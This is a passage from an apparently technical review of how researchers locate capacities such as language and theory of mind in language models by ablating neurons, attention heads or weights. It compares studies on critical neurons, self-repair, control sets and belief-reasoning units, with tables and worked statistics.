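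Optimal ablation can mislead when a researcher compares capacities, because a constant fitted to belief stories may suit the average belief story but be an unusual value during arithmetic. Using that constant for both tasks would then cause more spoofing in arithmetic and make the component look less specific to beliefs than it is. A mean taken over belief stories has the same problem. Computing a separate replacement for each task seems fairer, although the component is then no longer in exactly the same state across tasks.

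### Choosing a control

Even a large loss of information need not be specific to the capacity under study. The clearest evidence comes from *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, in which Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of neurons whose removal wrecks a model. They added random noise to a model's input and ranked its neurons by how much their activity changed. They then zeroed neurons from the top of the list until the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had risen tenfold. A model that always assigned equal probability to 20 words would have a perplexity of 20.

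In 21 models, disabling between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to make performance collapse. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has 72 billion weights and, by Qin and colleagues' count, over 1.1 billion neurons. Disabling three of those neurons raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 10 to 22,400 and reduced its scores to zero on all seven benchmarks, which covered factual questions, science, mathematics, code and following instructions.

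If a team had found these three neurons with a contrast task for mathematics and tested only mathematics, it would have seen the score fall from 31% to 0 when it ablated them. Ablating three random neurons would almost certainly have made no difference. The team could easily have announced that it had found the model's mathematics neurons.

One of the benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, offers four answers to each question, so a model that had lost all its knowledge of science but could still guess would score about 25%. A score of 0 means that the model no longer produced anything the scorer could count as a right answer, and we can't tell from that score whether the model still had the knowledge.

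Random controls are weak because importance is so unevenly distributed. Most neurons hardly matter individually, and a random set almost never includes the few that do. If 90 of 1.2 million neurons are critical, a random set of 90 has less than a 1% chance of containing even one of them. A random control therefore shows what happens when a network loses that many ordinary neurons. Other controls address other explanations:

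| Control set, equal in size to the chosen set | Explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random units from the whole network | Losing any units in that number does the damage | The chosen units may matter for everything |
| Units with the weakest response to the contrast | The damage has nothing to do with the response | Units without a preference may still serve every task |
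| Random units from the same layers and modules | The damage comes from where the units are | A few units may matter far more than their neighbours |
| Units with equally large activity | Removing large values does the damage | The chosen units may still matter for everything |

For the second control, Jamaa and colleagues ablated the lowest-ranked units. In social and mathematical tasks, this sometimes reduced performance more than ablating the top-ranked units did. None of the four controls tests whether the top-ranked units are specific to the capacity being studied.

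Controlling for the size of a unit's activity matters particularly when researchers select units with a t-test. Suppose the unit with activity near 50 averages 50.02 on sentences and 49.98 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.05 and 240 stimuli of each kind. Its t-value is about 8.8, so it would probably be selected. Zeroing it would wreck the network's performance on language, while zeroing randomly chosen units would have no effect.

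In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran more thorough controls on what they call keystone neurons. A "neuron" here is any single output of a matrix in an attention or feed-forward layer. They gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, code and a word problem in Chinese. They kept the neurons whose activity was among the largest in their layer and module on all four prompts, then zeroed them, starting with the highest-ranked. When they repeated the search with other prompts, they found largely the same neurons.

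In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 90 neurons were enough to take every benchmark to zero. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Neurons set to zero | Number | General knowledge | Mathematics | Multilingual mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.3 | 49.6 | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Keystone neurons | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 90 | 70.6 | 48.6 | 77.0 | 54.5 |
| Random within one type of module (lowest score of six types) | 90 | 70.2 | 45.0 | 76.4 | 52.6 |
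| Neurons with the largest weights | 90 | 67.6 | 29.5 | 64.5 | 44.3 |
| Random | 14,272 | 49.7 | 13.0 | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Random | 144,064 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It took about 1,600 times as many randomly chosen neurons to do the same damage. The controls also make it unlikely that module type or weight size explains the collapse.

The controls don't include a set of neurons matched for size of activity, the property Ji and colleagues used to select the keystone neurons. Keystone neurons have large activity that varies little from token to token, like the unit with activity near 50, so spoofing is an obvious possible explanation for the loss of performance. Ji and colleagues checked this by replacing each neuron's activity with its mean over a response, or with its value at the first generated token. The scores were still zero, so the neurons don't simply supply constants that the rest of the network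 relies on. A single mean could still be a bad fit for particular tokens, and the study doesn't try an optimal constant.

Two of the other tests give less support to the idea that the neurons carry vital information. When Ji and colleagues replaced each keystone neuron with a random neuron from the same layer and module, the model also collapsed. But most neurons have activity much closer to zero than keystone neurons do, so this replacement is not very different from zeroing. They also multiplied the keystone neurons' activity by a constant in two Qwen2.5 models, and both increases and decreases caused steep losses. Multiplying a value by a constant other than zero deletes no information, so the harm from this rescaling is all spoofing by Li and Janson's distinction.

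Very different kinds of damage can also produce a benchmark score of zero. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, disabling the keystone neurons raised perplexity on web text from 12 to 522. In Qwen3-8B, it raised perplexity only from 15.7 to 19.5, but scores on all four benchmarks also fell to zero. Qwen3-8B could still predict text reasonably well, so its failure may have had more to do with producing complete answers than with language in general.

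High activity does not reliably identify critical neurons. Qin and colleagues zeroed up to 1,000 of the most active neurons in three models with 70 billion or more weights and saw only modest increases in perplexity. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, found the opposite in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. When they ranked neurons by activity alone and zeroed the top four outputs of the feed-forward layers, the model produced nothing meaningful. Zeroing four random neurons had a negligible effect. They had to zero between 1,000 and 14,400 neurons, depending on the objects in the images, before InstructBLIP, another image model with 7 billion weights, collapsed.

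Lu and colleagues also show how a second measure can distinguish kinds of damage. They measured both perplexity and how well the model's description matched the image. Zeroing neurons in the vision parts lowered the matching score to about chance but raised perplexity only a few-fold. The models still wrote fluently but described the images wrongly. Zeroing critical neurons in the language part made both scores drastically worse. This is only a single dissociation, since a model that can't write can't describe an image either, but it tells us more than a fall in the matching score alone.

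### Backups and self-repair

Ablation can also miss a part that the network uses. Suppose one network can do a task with either of two parts, A or B, and another network needs both. Each network scores 90% when intact, and guessing would give 50%.

| Disabled | Either part suffices | Both parts are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% |
| A | 90% | 50% |
| B | 90% | 50% |
| A and B | 50% | 50% |

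In the network with a backup, a researcher who disables one part at a time will conclude that neither matters. Only the joint ablation shows that the task depends on the pair. One way to describe the difference is to subtract the separate losses from the joint loss:

$$I = D_{AB} - D_A - D_B$$

where $D$ is the loss in percentage points. With a backup, $I$ is 40 − 0 − 0 = 40. When both parts are necessary, it is 40 − 40 − 40 = −40. Parts that make separate, additive contributions would give zero.

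Qin and colleagues' critical neurons fit the first pattern closely. Qin and colleagues disabled every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose perplexity was 17.9 before any ablation. Disabling one neuron raised it to at most 18.5, disabling any three raised it to between 22.7 and 24.9, and disabling all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Any one of the four therefore seems to be enough to keep the model working. Qin and colleagues instead describe the neurons as a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends critically on the others, but in such a circuit, disabling one should have stopped the rest from working.

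Backups can also become more active when another part fails. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter language model that completed factual statements, such as which sport a given athlete plays. For each layer, they computed the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top-ranked next word. They then replaced the layer's output with outputs from other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

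For most prompts and layers, the preferred word's score fell by less than the disabled layer's direct effect. One would expect it to fall by at least that much, since later layers also lose whatever they took from the disabled layer. But when McGrath and colleagues disabled one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and later feed-forward layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. Suppose the disabled layer had been adding 3 points. If a later attention layer adds 1.5 more and a feed-forward layer subtracts 0.5 less, the score falls by only 1.

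McGrath and colleagues found this surprising because the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units at each training step and so encourages a network to develop backups. The compensation was only partial on average, so ablation tended to underestimate a layer's role without hiding it completely.

Some of the apparent repair after an ablation comes only from the rescaling of the model's final vector. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examines an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where the only later step an ablation can affect is the final division of the vector by its size. Suppose the head contributes 1 to the right answer's lead over a wrong one, the rest of the model contributes 9, and the division is by 2. The lead is 10/2 = 5. If removing the head shrinks the vector so that the division is by 1.7, the lead becomes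 9/1.7 ≈ 5.3. The paper reports such a case, in which zeroing a head that supported the right answer increased that answer's lead.

Disabling several components together prevents them from acting as backups for one another, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 576 attention heads has 165,600 pairs and nearly 32 million triples. Another option is to ablate a set of units selected by a contrast. Units outside the set may still compensate for the loss, so a small drop in performance is weak evidence that the network doesn't normally use the set.

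### Ablations that improve a task

Removing a component sometimes makes a network better at a task. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for such cases among the attention heads of three models with about 3 billion parameters each. They zeroed each head in turn, selected the ten whose removal helped most, and then tried removing every pair and triple of those ten. They chose the best combination on one set of questions and tested it on another.

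Performance on the new questions rose in all twelve combinations of model and task. The largest gain was in SmolLM3, whose accuracy on 1,000 arithmetic problems rose from 70.4% to 83.5%, which is too much to be luck. Some of the smaller gains could be luck, such as SmolLM3's improvement in programming from 50.4% to 52.0%, or 8 problems out of 500. The search would miss heads whose removal helps only in combination, so it can't show that a model has no harmful heads for a task.

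Spoofing normally makes ablation look more damaging than it is, so it is a less natural explanation for an improvement. The rescaling in the final layer doesn't explain the improvement, because it enlarges all the scores together and doesn't change which answer scores highest. The removed heads could still have affected something superficial, such as the format of the answers. Nguyen and colleagues don't identify what the heads compute.

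They do show mathematically how training can produce a head that harms a task. In their simplified model, two tasks share an input $U$. Task A requires the network to ignore $U$, while task B requires it to multiply $U$ by $a$. The network must use the same coefficient $w$ in both tasks, so the part of the squared error that depends on $w$ is

$$E_A = w^2, \qquad E_B = (w - a)^2$$

Training on both tasks equally leads to the compromise $w = a/2$, which is optimal for the two tasks together but not for either one alone. If $a = 2$, then $w = 1$ and each task has an error of 1. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with small random starting weights, training concentrates each input in one of the model's three heads. The head that ends up with $U$ has a (2/3)² = 4/9 chance of carrying neither of the other two inputs. In that case, removing it sets $w$ to 0, so task A's error falls from 1 to 0 and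 task B's rises from 1 to 4.

Similar conflicts appear among neurons in the feed-forward layers of real models. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, used gradients to find neurons that raise ("good") or lower ("bad") the probability of the right answer in four language tasks, including sentiment classification and common-sense questions. Zeroing 100 bad neurons raised accuracy by an average of 10.8% of its original value in LLaMA 2-7B and 19.3% in Baichuan 2-7B, but only 3.7% in LLaMA 2-13B. Doubling the same neurons' activity lowered accuracy by 26% to 45%. Changing random or highly active neurons instead had almost no effect. Some neurons were good for one task and bad for another. The evaluation is fairly small, with 100 questions per task, each in three orderings of the answers.

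These results make it hard to tell what a part is for by testing only one task. In Nguyen and colleagues' simplified model, the head that carries $U$ supports task B, and it harms performance on task A because the two tasks share the network. To a researcher who tested only task A, the head would look like a defect or a mechanism for suppressing that task. A study that ranked components by the size of the change in performance, ignoring its direction, would list the head as important for task A, even though removing it would improve performance on that task.

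## Contrast and ablation combined: language and social reasoning

Three research teams used a contrast task to choose units in language models, disabled those units, and tested what the models could still do. Disabling the units chosen for language impaired the models far more than disabling random units. The teams disagree about social reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues found an effect in some models, Jamaa and colleagues came to doubt that the method finds social units, and Tsvilodub and colleagues found a small effect across many models. All three teams disabled block-output units by setting them to zero, so some of the damage in each study may come from the zeros themselves.

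### Disabling the language units

The published version of the study by AlKhamissi and colleagues covers 18 models. The team used ten in the language experiments and ten in the social ones, with two in both. For language, they disabled the top 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% of units in the localiser's ranking and compared the effect with that of disabling three random sets of the same size. In an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 0.125% is about 164 units.

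They used three benchmarks. SyntaxGym tests syntax, BLiMP presents pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar or meaning, and GLUE covers broader tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. The model's answer is the candidate to which it assigns the higher probability.

They report the result as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two means by the standard deviation of the scores:

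$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{intact}} - \bar{x}_{\text{ablated}}}{s}$$

Disabling 0.125% of units gave d = 0.8 for language units and 0.1 for random units, where 0.8 is conventionally a large effect. Percentage points are easier to interpret, because d depends on how much the scores vary. Averaged over the ten models and three benchmarks, the intact models scored 73.3%. The average fell to 61.0% without the top 0.125% of language units and to 44.8% without the top 1%. With the same percentages of random units disabled, it was 73.1% and 70.9%. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B without its language units produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

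The models' scores fell at different rates. Gemma-2B lost 24 points with the first 0.125% of units ablated and only 7 more by 1%, while LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct lost less than 2 points at 0.125% and 21 by 1%. A gradual decline suggests that many of the units contribute. A sudden one could mean that a few indispensable units happened to rank near the top, although Gemma-2B was also close to guessing after its first drop, so its score could not fall much further.

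The experiment shows that the models need these units, but it can't show that the units serve only language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails every task given in words. A patient with aphasia can show that her arithmetic is intact by doing a page of written sums. The equivalent for a language model would be an input without English, such as "17 + 25 =", or a picture for a model that accepts images. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest testing with images as future work. A smaller ablation might also help, because LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct could still read almost normally without its top 0.125% of units.

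### Social units in ten models

For social reasoning, the team switched to models trained to follow instructions and disabled the top 1% of units from the localiser that used ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories. They then tested the models on ToMi, a set of 620 short computer-generated stories in which someone moves an object from one container to another. In 231 stories, a character is absent during the move and so has a false belief about where the object is, while in the other 389 the character sees the move and has a true belief. The model chooses between the two containers.

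AlKhamissi and colleagues report a social effect in four of the ten models. Units from the arithmetic localiser had the corresponding effect on mathematics in three. The scores in their preprint show a mixed result. In the table below, extra loss is the score with random units disabled minus the score with social units disabled, so a positive number means the social units mattered more.

| Model | False beliefs, intact (%) | Social units disabled (%) | Random units disabled (%) | Extra loss, false beliefs (points) | Extra loss, average of false and true beliefs (points) |
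|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 12.1 | 2.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 63.6 | 49.4 | 59.9 | 10.5 | −0.7 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 78.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 | 10.1 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 23.8 | 20.8 | 32.5 | 11.7 | 0.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 9.5 | 16.9 | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 50.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
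| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.8 | 93.5 | 92.4 | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 | −30.2 | −13.3 |
| Mean | 61.7 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

The first four models are the clearest cases. LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B also show a sizeable extra loss, but only because disabling random units improved their very poor scores.

A score of 10% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. LLaMA-3.2-3B answered 93% of the true-belief questions correctly, so it was almost always naming the container that held the object at the end of the story. Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite tendency, scoring 98% on false beliefs and 42% on true ones. The false-belief score therefore depends partly on which container a model tends to name, and an ablation can change that tendency. Phi-3.5-Mini fell from 51% to 18% on false beliefs and rose from 86% to at least 97% on true ones, whether the ablation removed social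 or random units.

Averaging the two kinds of question cancels out much of this tendency. The extra loss in LLaMA-2-13B then disappears, and the mean over the ten models drops from 2.9 points to 0.2. But the average could also hide a real deficit. A model that could no longer work out what people believe, but could still track the object's location, would always name the real location, so it would fail the false-belief questions and pass the true-belief ones. A model that had become biased toward the last container mentioned would give the same answers. Distinguishing the two would also require asking where the object was at the beginning.

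In Qwen2.5-3B, oddly, ablating random units did much more damage than ablating social ones. The score of 46.9% is an average over three random sets, and at least two of them must have done serious damage, since one set could not have lowered the average that far even with a score of zero. Random sets may do this fairly often when the units are block outputs. If one entry of the running sum is indispensable at each of 32 depths, a random 1% of units has a 28% chance of including it at least once.

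### Arithmetic units and social tests

Jamaa and colleagues, a team that includes two researchers from the earlier study, repeated the social experiment on a larger scale, using eleven language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They also tested five vision-language models with up to 90 billion parameters, but only on mathematical and visual problems.

The team kept the same twenty localiser stories but used three social benchmarks instead of one: the 231 false-belief questions from ToMi; 686 from OpenToM, whose longer stories give the characters personalities and intentions; and 642 questions from FanToM, which is based on conversations that people join and leave. They compared the top 1% of units with the 1% that had the lowest t-values and with 15 random sets.

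Disabling the top-ranked units did not harm performance significantly more than disabling the control units on any benchmark. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, disabling the lowest-ranked units did significantly more harm than disabling the top-ranked or random ones. The lowest-ranked units respond more to easy sums than to hard ones, and a model may well need them to solve mathematics problems, although Jamaa and colleagues call the result unexpected.

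The social result is closer to the earlier study than it looks. Jamaa and colleagues tested the extra loss across models with a paired t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the mean extra loss, $s_d$ is its standard deviation across models, and $n$ is the number of models. Applied to the false-belief scores of the ten models in the table, the test gives a mean of 2.9, a standard deviation of 12.5 and a t of 0.7. Significance would require about 2.3. The data behind "four of ten models" would thus also have produced "no significant effect" if the team had tested the average. Without Qwen2.5-3B, t would be 3.9. That isn't a good reason to exclude the model, but it shows how much a comparison of about ten models can depend on one of them.

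The cross-task comparison is stronger evidence against the localiser. On all three social benchmarks, disabling the top units from the arithmetic localiser lowered scores more than disabling the top units from the social one. Disabling the arithmetic units harmed performance on MATH no more than disabling random ones, which is evidence against their being a general system for effortful reasoning, like the brain's multiple-demand network. Such a system could explain the social results, because questions about beliefs can take effort too, but it should also matter for mathematics.

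The number of stimuli may also explain the result. The arithmetic localiser had 100 problems per condition and the social one had ten stories, so chance probably played a larger role in selecting the social units. If most of the social units were selected by chance, disabling them would be much like disabling random units. Either way, the result counts against the claim that these units are specific to theory of mind. Jamaa and colleagues ran the comparison in only one direction and did not test the social units on mathematics.

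### What the regression coefficients mean

Tsvilodub and colleagues asked instead whether models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task was correlated (r = 0.68), and a model's theory-of-mind accuracy predicted its pragmatic accuracy better than its scores on two language benchmarks did. These correlations could still reflect general reasoning ability, so the team then used ablation.

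They disabled the units chosen by each of eight localisers in 20 models. As a control, they disabled an equal number of units with no significant preference for either condition. They tested each model on 19 to 24 theory-of-mind and pragmatics datasets, leaving out any on which the intact model did no better than chance. They also tested general language ability with BLiMP and SNLI. SNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

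To summarise thousands of scores, they fitted a beta regression, a model for outcomes between 0 and 1. In its usual form, it predicts the log-odds of a correct answer:

$$\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \text{model type} + \text{model size} + \text{ablation} \times \text{domain}$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected accuracy, and the last term lets each ablation have a different effect on theory of mind, pragmatics and language. A coefficient of 0.25 means a drop of 0.25 in log-odds. The size of that drop in percentage points depends on the model's starting accuracy. For example, an accuracy of 70% has log-odds of 0.85, and subtracting 0.25 gives 0.60, or an accuracy of 64.5%.

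| Comparison | Coefficient (95% credible interval) | Equivalent for a model that scores 70% intact |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind: intact against social ablation | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 5.5 points |
| Theory of mind: control against social ablation | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | 1.4 points |
| Pragmatics: intact against social ablation | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 6.7 points |
| Pragmatics: control against social ablation | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 1.6 points |
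| Language: intact against social ablation | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | 2.8 points |
| Loss on pragmatics minus loss on language | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) | 3.9 points |

A 95% credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the assumptions of the regression. The intervals for the first four comparisons exclude zero, so Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the social units support both theory of mind and pragmatics. But on theory of mind, ablating control units that don't distinguish the conditions accounts for 0.19 of the 0.25 damage, or about three quarters. Only the remaining 0.06 is evidence that the localiser selected the right units.

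The team also predicted that the social ablation would not harm language, and they count this as supported because the interval for language includes zero. But the interval also includes 0.30, the loss on pragmatics, so language may have been harmed as much as pragmatics or not at all. The interval is probably wide because only two benchmarks measured language. The team acknowledge that a direct comparison of the two losses (the last row) was also inconclusive.

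The averages also combine localisers that behave differently. Ablation harmed both theory of mind and pragmatics more than the control did for only two localisers, one based on stories about beliefs and desires and the other on stories about economic games. The beliefs-and-desires result was clear when the team chose units by the simple rule and marginal when they used the conjunctive one. The games localiser was the only one whose ablation credibly harmed language, so only the beliefs-and-desires localiser produced extra harm to both social tasks without a detectable loss of language.

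### The effect on object tracking

Tsvilodub and colleagues then tested some of the models on two non-social abilities, entity tracking (following what is where as a text describes changes) and reasoning by analogy. Disabling the units from the beliefs-and-desires localiser or the games localiser affected entity tracking about as much as it affected theory of mind and pragmatics, but affected the other datasets less consistently.

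The contrast may partly explain this, because the belief stories require more tracking than their controls. This explanation doesn't work for the games localiser, which uses the same story in both conditions. Its control question, about how much money a player will have, seems to require at least as much tracking as the question about what the player believes.

The models more likely use some of the same units for both abilities. Many of the theory-of-mind datasets consist of false-belief stories about moved objects, so a model that lost track of objects would fail them even if it could still reason about other minds. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may rely on shared tracking mechanisms. The units could also be important for following any detailed text, which would fit the loss of language with the games localiser, though the weaker effect on analogies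 counts somewhat against this.

### Where the designs differ

| | AlKhamissi and colleagues | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the social experiment | 10, up to 13 billion parameters | 11, from 3 to 72 billion | 20, from four families |
| Localiser stimuli | 10 belief and 10 photograph stories | The same 20 stories | 1,400 new stories in four sets |
| Activity measured | Average over all tokens | Average over all tokens | Last token before the answer |
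| Units disabled | Top 1% | Top 1% | Significant units, at most 1% |
| Control ablation | 3 random sets | 15 random sets; units with the lowest t-values | Units with no significant preference |
| Social tests | ToMi, false and true beliefs | False beliefs in ToMi and OpenToM; FanToM | 19 to 24 datasets per model |
| Scoring | More probable answer | Letter that the model generates | More probable answer, averaged per token |
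| Other abilities tested after the social ablation | None | None | Language, entity tracking, analogies |
| Reported result | Effect in 4 of 10 models | No significant effect | Small effect beyond the control |

Differences in statistical power could explain much of the conflict. A t-test on eleven models would miss an extra loss of 1.4 points, as in the regression, if their results varied as much as those of the ten models in the earlier study. It would then detect only a mean difference of about 8 points or more. Tsvilodub and colleagues had more models and many more datasets, and they excluded datasets on which a model had no accuracy to lose. All three sets of results are compatible with a small average effect.

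The number of stories probably matters too, because fewer of the selected units are there by chance with 100 stories per condition than with ten. Measuring activity at the last token may also help, because it avoids averaging a brief response over a whole story. The studies changed both at once, so their results don't show which one made the difference.

The scoring method could explain some of the null result. Jamaa and colleagues labelled the answers with letters and required the model to generate the right one. A damaged model that still favours the right container may fail to produce its letter, for reasons that have nothing to do with beliefs. Such failures add noise to every condition and make a small social effect harder to detect. Comparing the probabilities of the answers instead would avoid these formatting failures.

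Model size is a weaker candidate. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no credible difference in how much the ablation harmed small, medium and large models, but the intervals were wide enough to include a moderate difference.

All three teams chose units by their response, which may be a poor guide to what a model uses. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, instead chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. Disabling the neurons chosen for one social task lowered accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and by 2.0% on tasks from other domains.

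### An experiment that could decide

A better localiser would use two questions about the same story. In the story, Tom leaves his keys in the bowl, and Mia moves them to the drawer while he is out. The model would then answer either "Where will Tom look first?" or "Where were the keys when Tom left?" The right answer to both is the bowl, and both require the model to track the keys, but only the first is about Tom's mind. In a second version, Tom watches Mia move the keys, so the first answer becomes "the drawer" and the other stays "the bowl". A model that always named the same container would then get one of the questions wrong.

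A second localiser would find tracking units by contrasting the question about where the keys were with one that needs no tracking, such as "Who went for a run?" The researchers would disable each set of units in turn, using mean or resampled values instead of zeros, and compare the damage with that from many random sets matched for layer and typical activity. After every ablation they would test beliefs, tracking, grammar and arithmetic, with questions of similar difficulty for the intact model. The main explanations predict different results:

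| Explanation | Social units disabled | Tracking units disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Separate social units use the output of tracking | Belief questions fail, tracking survives | Both fail |
| One mechanism serves both | Both fail | Both fail |
| The units matter for everything | Both fail, and so do grammar and arithmetic | The same |
| The social localiser found nothing useful | No more harm than from the matched random sets | Both fail |

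The experiment would need many more questions than ToMi provides. With 231 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error of a single score is 3 percentage points, twice the size of the effect in the regression. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 8,400 questions.

If reasoning about a character's beliefs about misplaced objects depends on tracking, these tests alone can't produce a double dissociation, because disabling the tracking units should harm both abilities. Adding questions about what a character wants could produce one. These questions require theory of mind but little tracking, so a model should still answer them without its tracking units but fail without its social units.

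## Evidence from the weights: sensitive parameters, masks and clusters

Weights are the same on every input, so a contrast task can't pick them out. To look for a capacity in the weights, researchers have instead estimated how much a task depends on each weight, searched for a small set of weights that still performs the task, or divided the network into groups of strongly connected neurons.

### Measuring sensitivity

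Changing one weight by a small amount $\delta$ changes the average loss by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx g\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2} h\,\delta^2$$

where $g$ is the slope of the loss and $h$ is its curvature. Late in training the average slope is close to zero, so the damage depends mainly on the curvature. Computing the curvature for billions of weights is expensive. The diagonal Fisher estimate replaces it with the average squared gradient over $n$ examples:

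$$F_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss on example $j$ and $\theta_i$ is the weight. Suppose a weight's gradients on four stories are 0.3, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. They average zero, but their squares average 0.05, so $F$ is 0.05 and changing the weight by 0.2 should raise the loss by about ½ × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.001. A weight whose gradients are all 0.01 or −0.01 has an $F$ of 0.0001, so it is 500 times less sensitive.

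A diagonal estimate treats each weight separately, so it misses weights that can compensate for each other's removal. Disabling one component at a time has the same limitation.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, used this estimate to look for the weights behind theory of mind. When they altered the weights most sensitive to belief stories, the models also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. They therefore made a second list of the weights most sensitive to C4, a large collection of web pages, and removed any weight that appeared on both lists. In this invented example, each list holds the top two of four weights:

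| Weight | $F$ on belief stories | $F$ on web text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.050 | 0.055 | Selected |
| B | 0.040 | 0.090 | Subtracted, because it is on both lists |
| C | 0.010 | 0.060 | Not selected |
| D | 0.001 | 0.001 | Not selected |

Weight A is kept even though it matters almost as much for web text as C does. This is likely to happen with the real lists because they are extremely short. If each contains 0.003% of the weights, a weight in the top 0.01% for general text can still count as specific to theory of mind.

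### Altering a few weights in fifteen models

Wu and colleagues set the selected weights to the average of the other weights in the same matrix. They did this in 14 Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and in Jamba-1.5-Mini, which represents word order differently.

The test stories came in two types. In one, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and Sam reads the label without looking inside. In the other, James leaves his keys in a drawer and his wife moves them while he is out. Each type also had three true-belief versions. For example, James might watch the move or hear about it afterwards. The table shows Wu and colleagues' scores (percentages correct), averaged separately over the two false-belief conditions and the six true-belief ones.

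| Model | False beliefs, before → after | True beliefs, before → after | Perplexity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57.0 → 26.0 | 63.3 → 56.7 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.8 → 80.0 | 55.2 → 42.3 | 8.30 → 8.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 → 53.0 | 61.7 → 50.3 | 6.25 → 6.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.5 → 35.0 | 62.3 → 52.2 | 7.22 → 8.37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.5 → 13.8 | 62.4 → 48.3 | 9.77 → 10.46 |
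| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 17.3 → 12.3 | 69.8 → 49.5 | 13.18 → 14.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0 → 36.5 | 52.5 → 45.1 | 7.82 → 7.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 42.5 → 37.3 | 66.3 → 55.7 | 11.06 → 11.44 |
| Qwen2-7B | 38.8 → 38.8 | 73.3 → 50.8 | 7.14 → 7.70 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 33.3 → 29.8 | 67.4 → 48.5 | 7.60 → 8.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8 → 18.8 | 72.9 → 51.7 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.5 → 33.8 | 46.2 → 39.6 | 7.46 → 8.20 |
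| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.8 → 17.8 | 64.4 → 59.1 | 13.15 → 14.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.3 → 18.3 | 60.1 → 50.8 | 25.06 → 28.30 |
| Mean of these 14 | 40.9 → 32.2 | 62.7 → 50.0 | |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 67.3 → 67.8 | 60.0 → 62.0 | 7.77 → 7.67 |

Altering the same number of randomly chosen weights made virtually no difference. The effect came from changing very few weights, at most about 200,000 of the 8 billion in Llama-3-8B.

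However, the loss extends to true beliefs. False-belief scores fell in 11 of the 14 models, while true-belief scores fell in all 14 and by more on average (12.7 points against 8.7). As a share of the original score, both fell by about a fifth. Wu and colleagues' headline measure averages all eight conditions, and three quarters of it comes from true-belief stories, which a model can answer questions about without reasoning about beliefs.

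Wu and colleagues describe the changes in perplexity as marginal, which is fair for most of the models. But the three models that lost 30 points or more on false beliefs also had the largest increases in perplexity, of 16% to 21%, so their general performance suffered most too.

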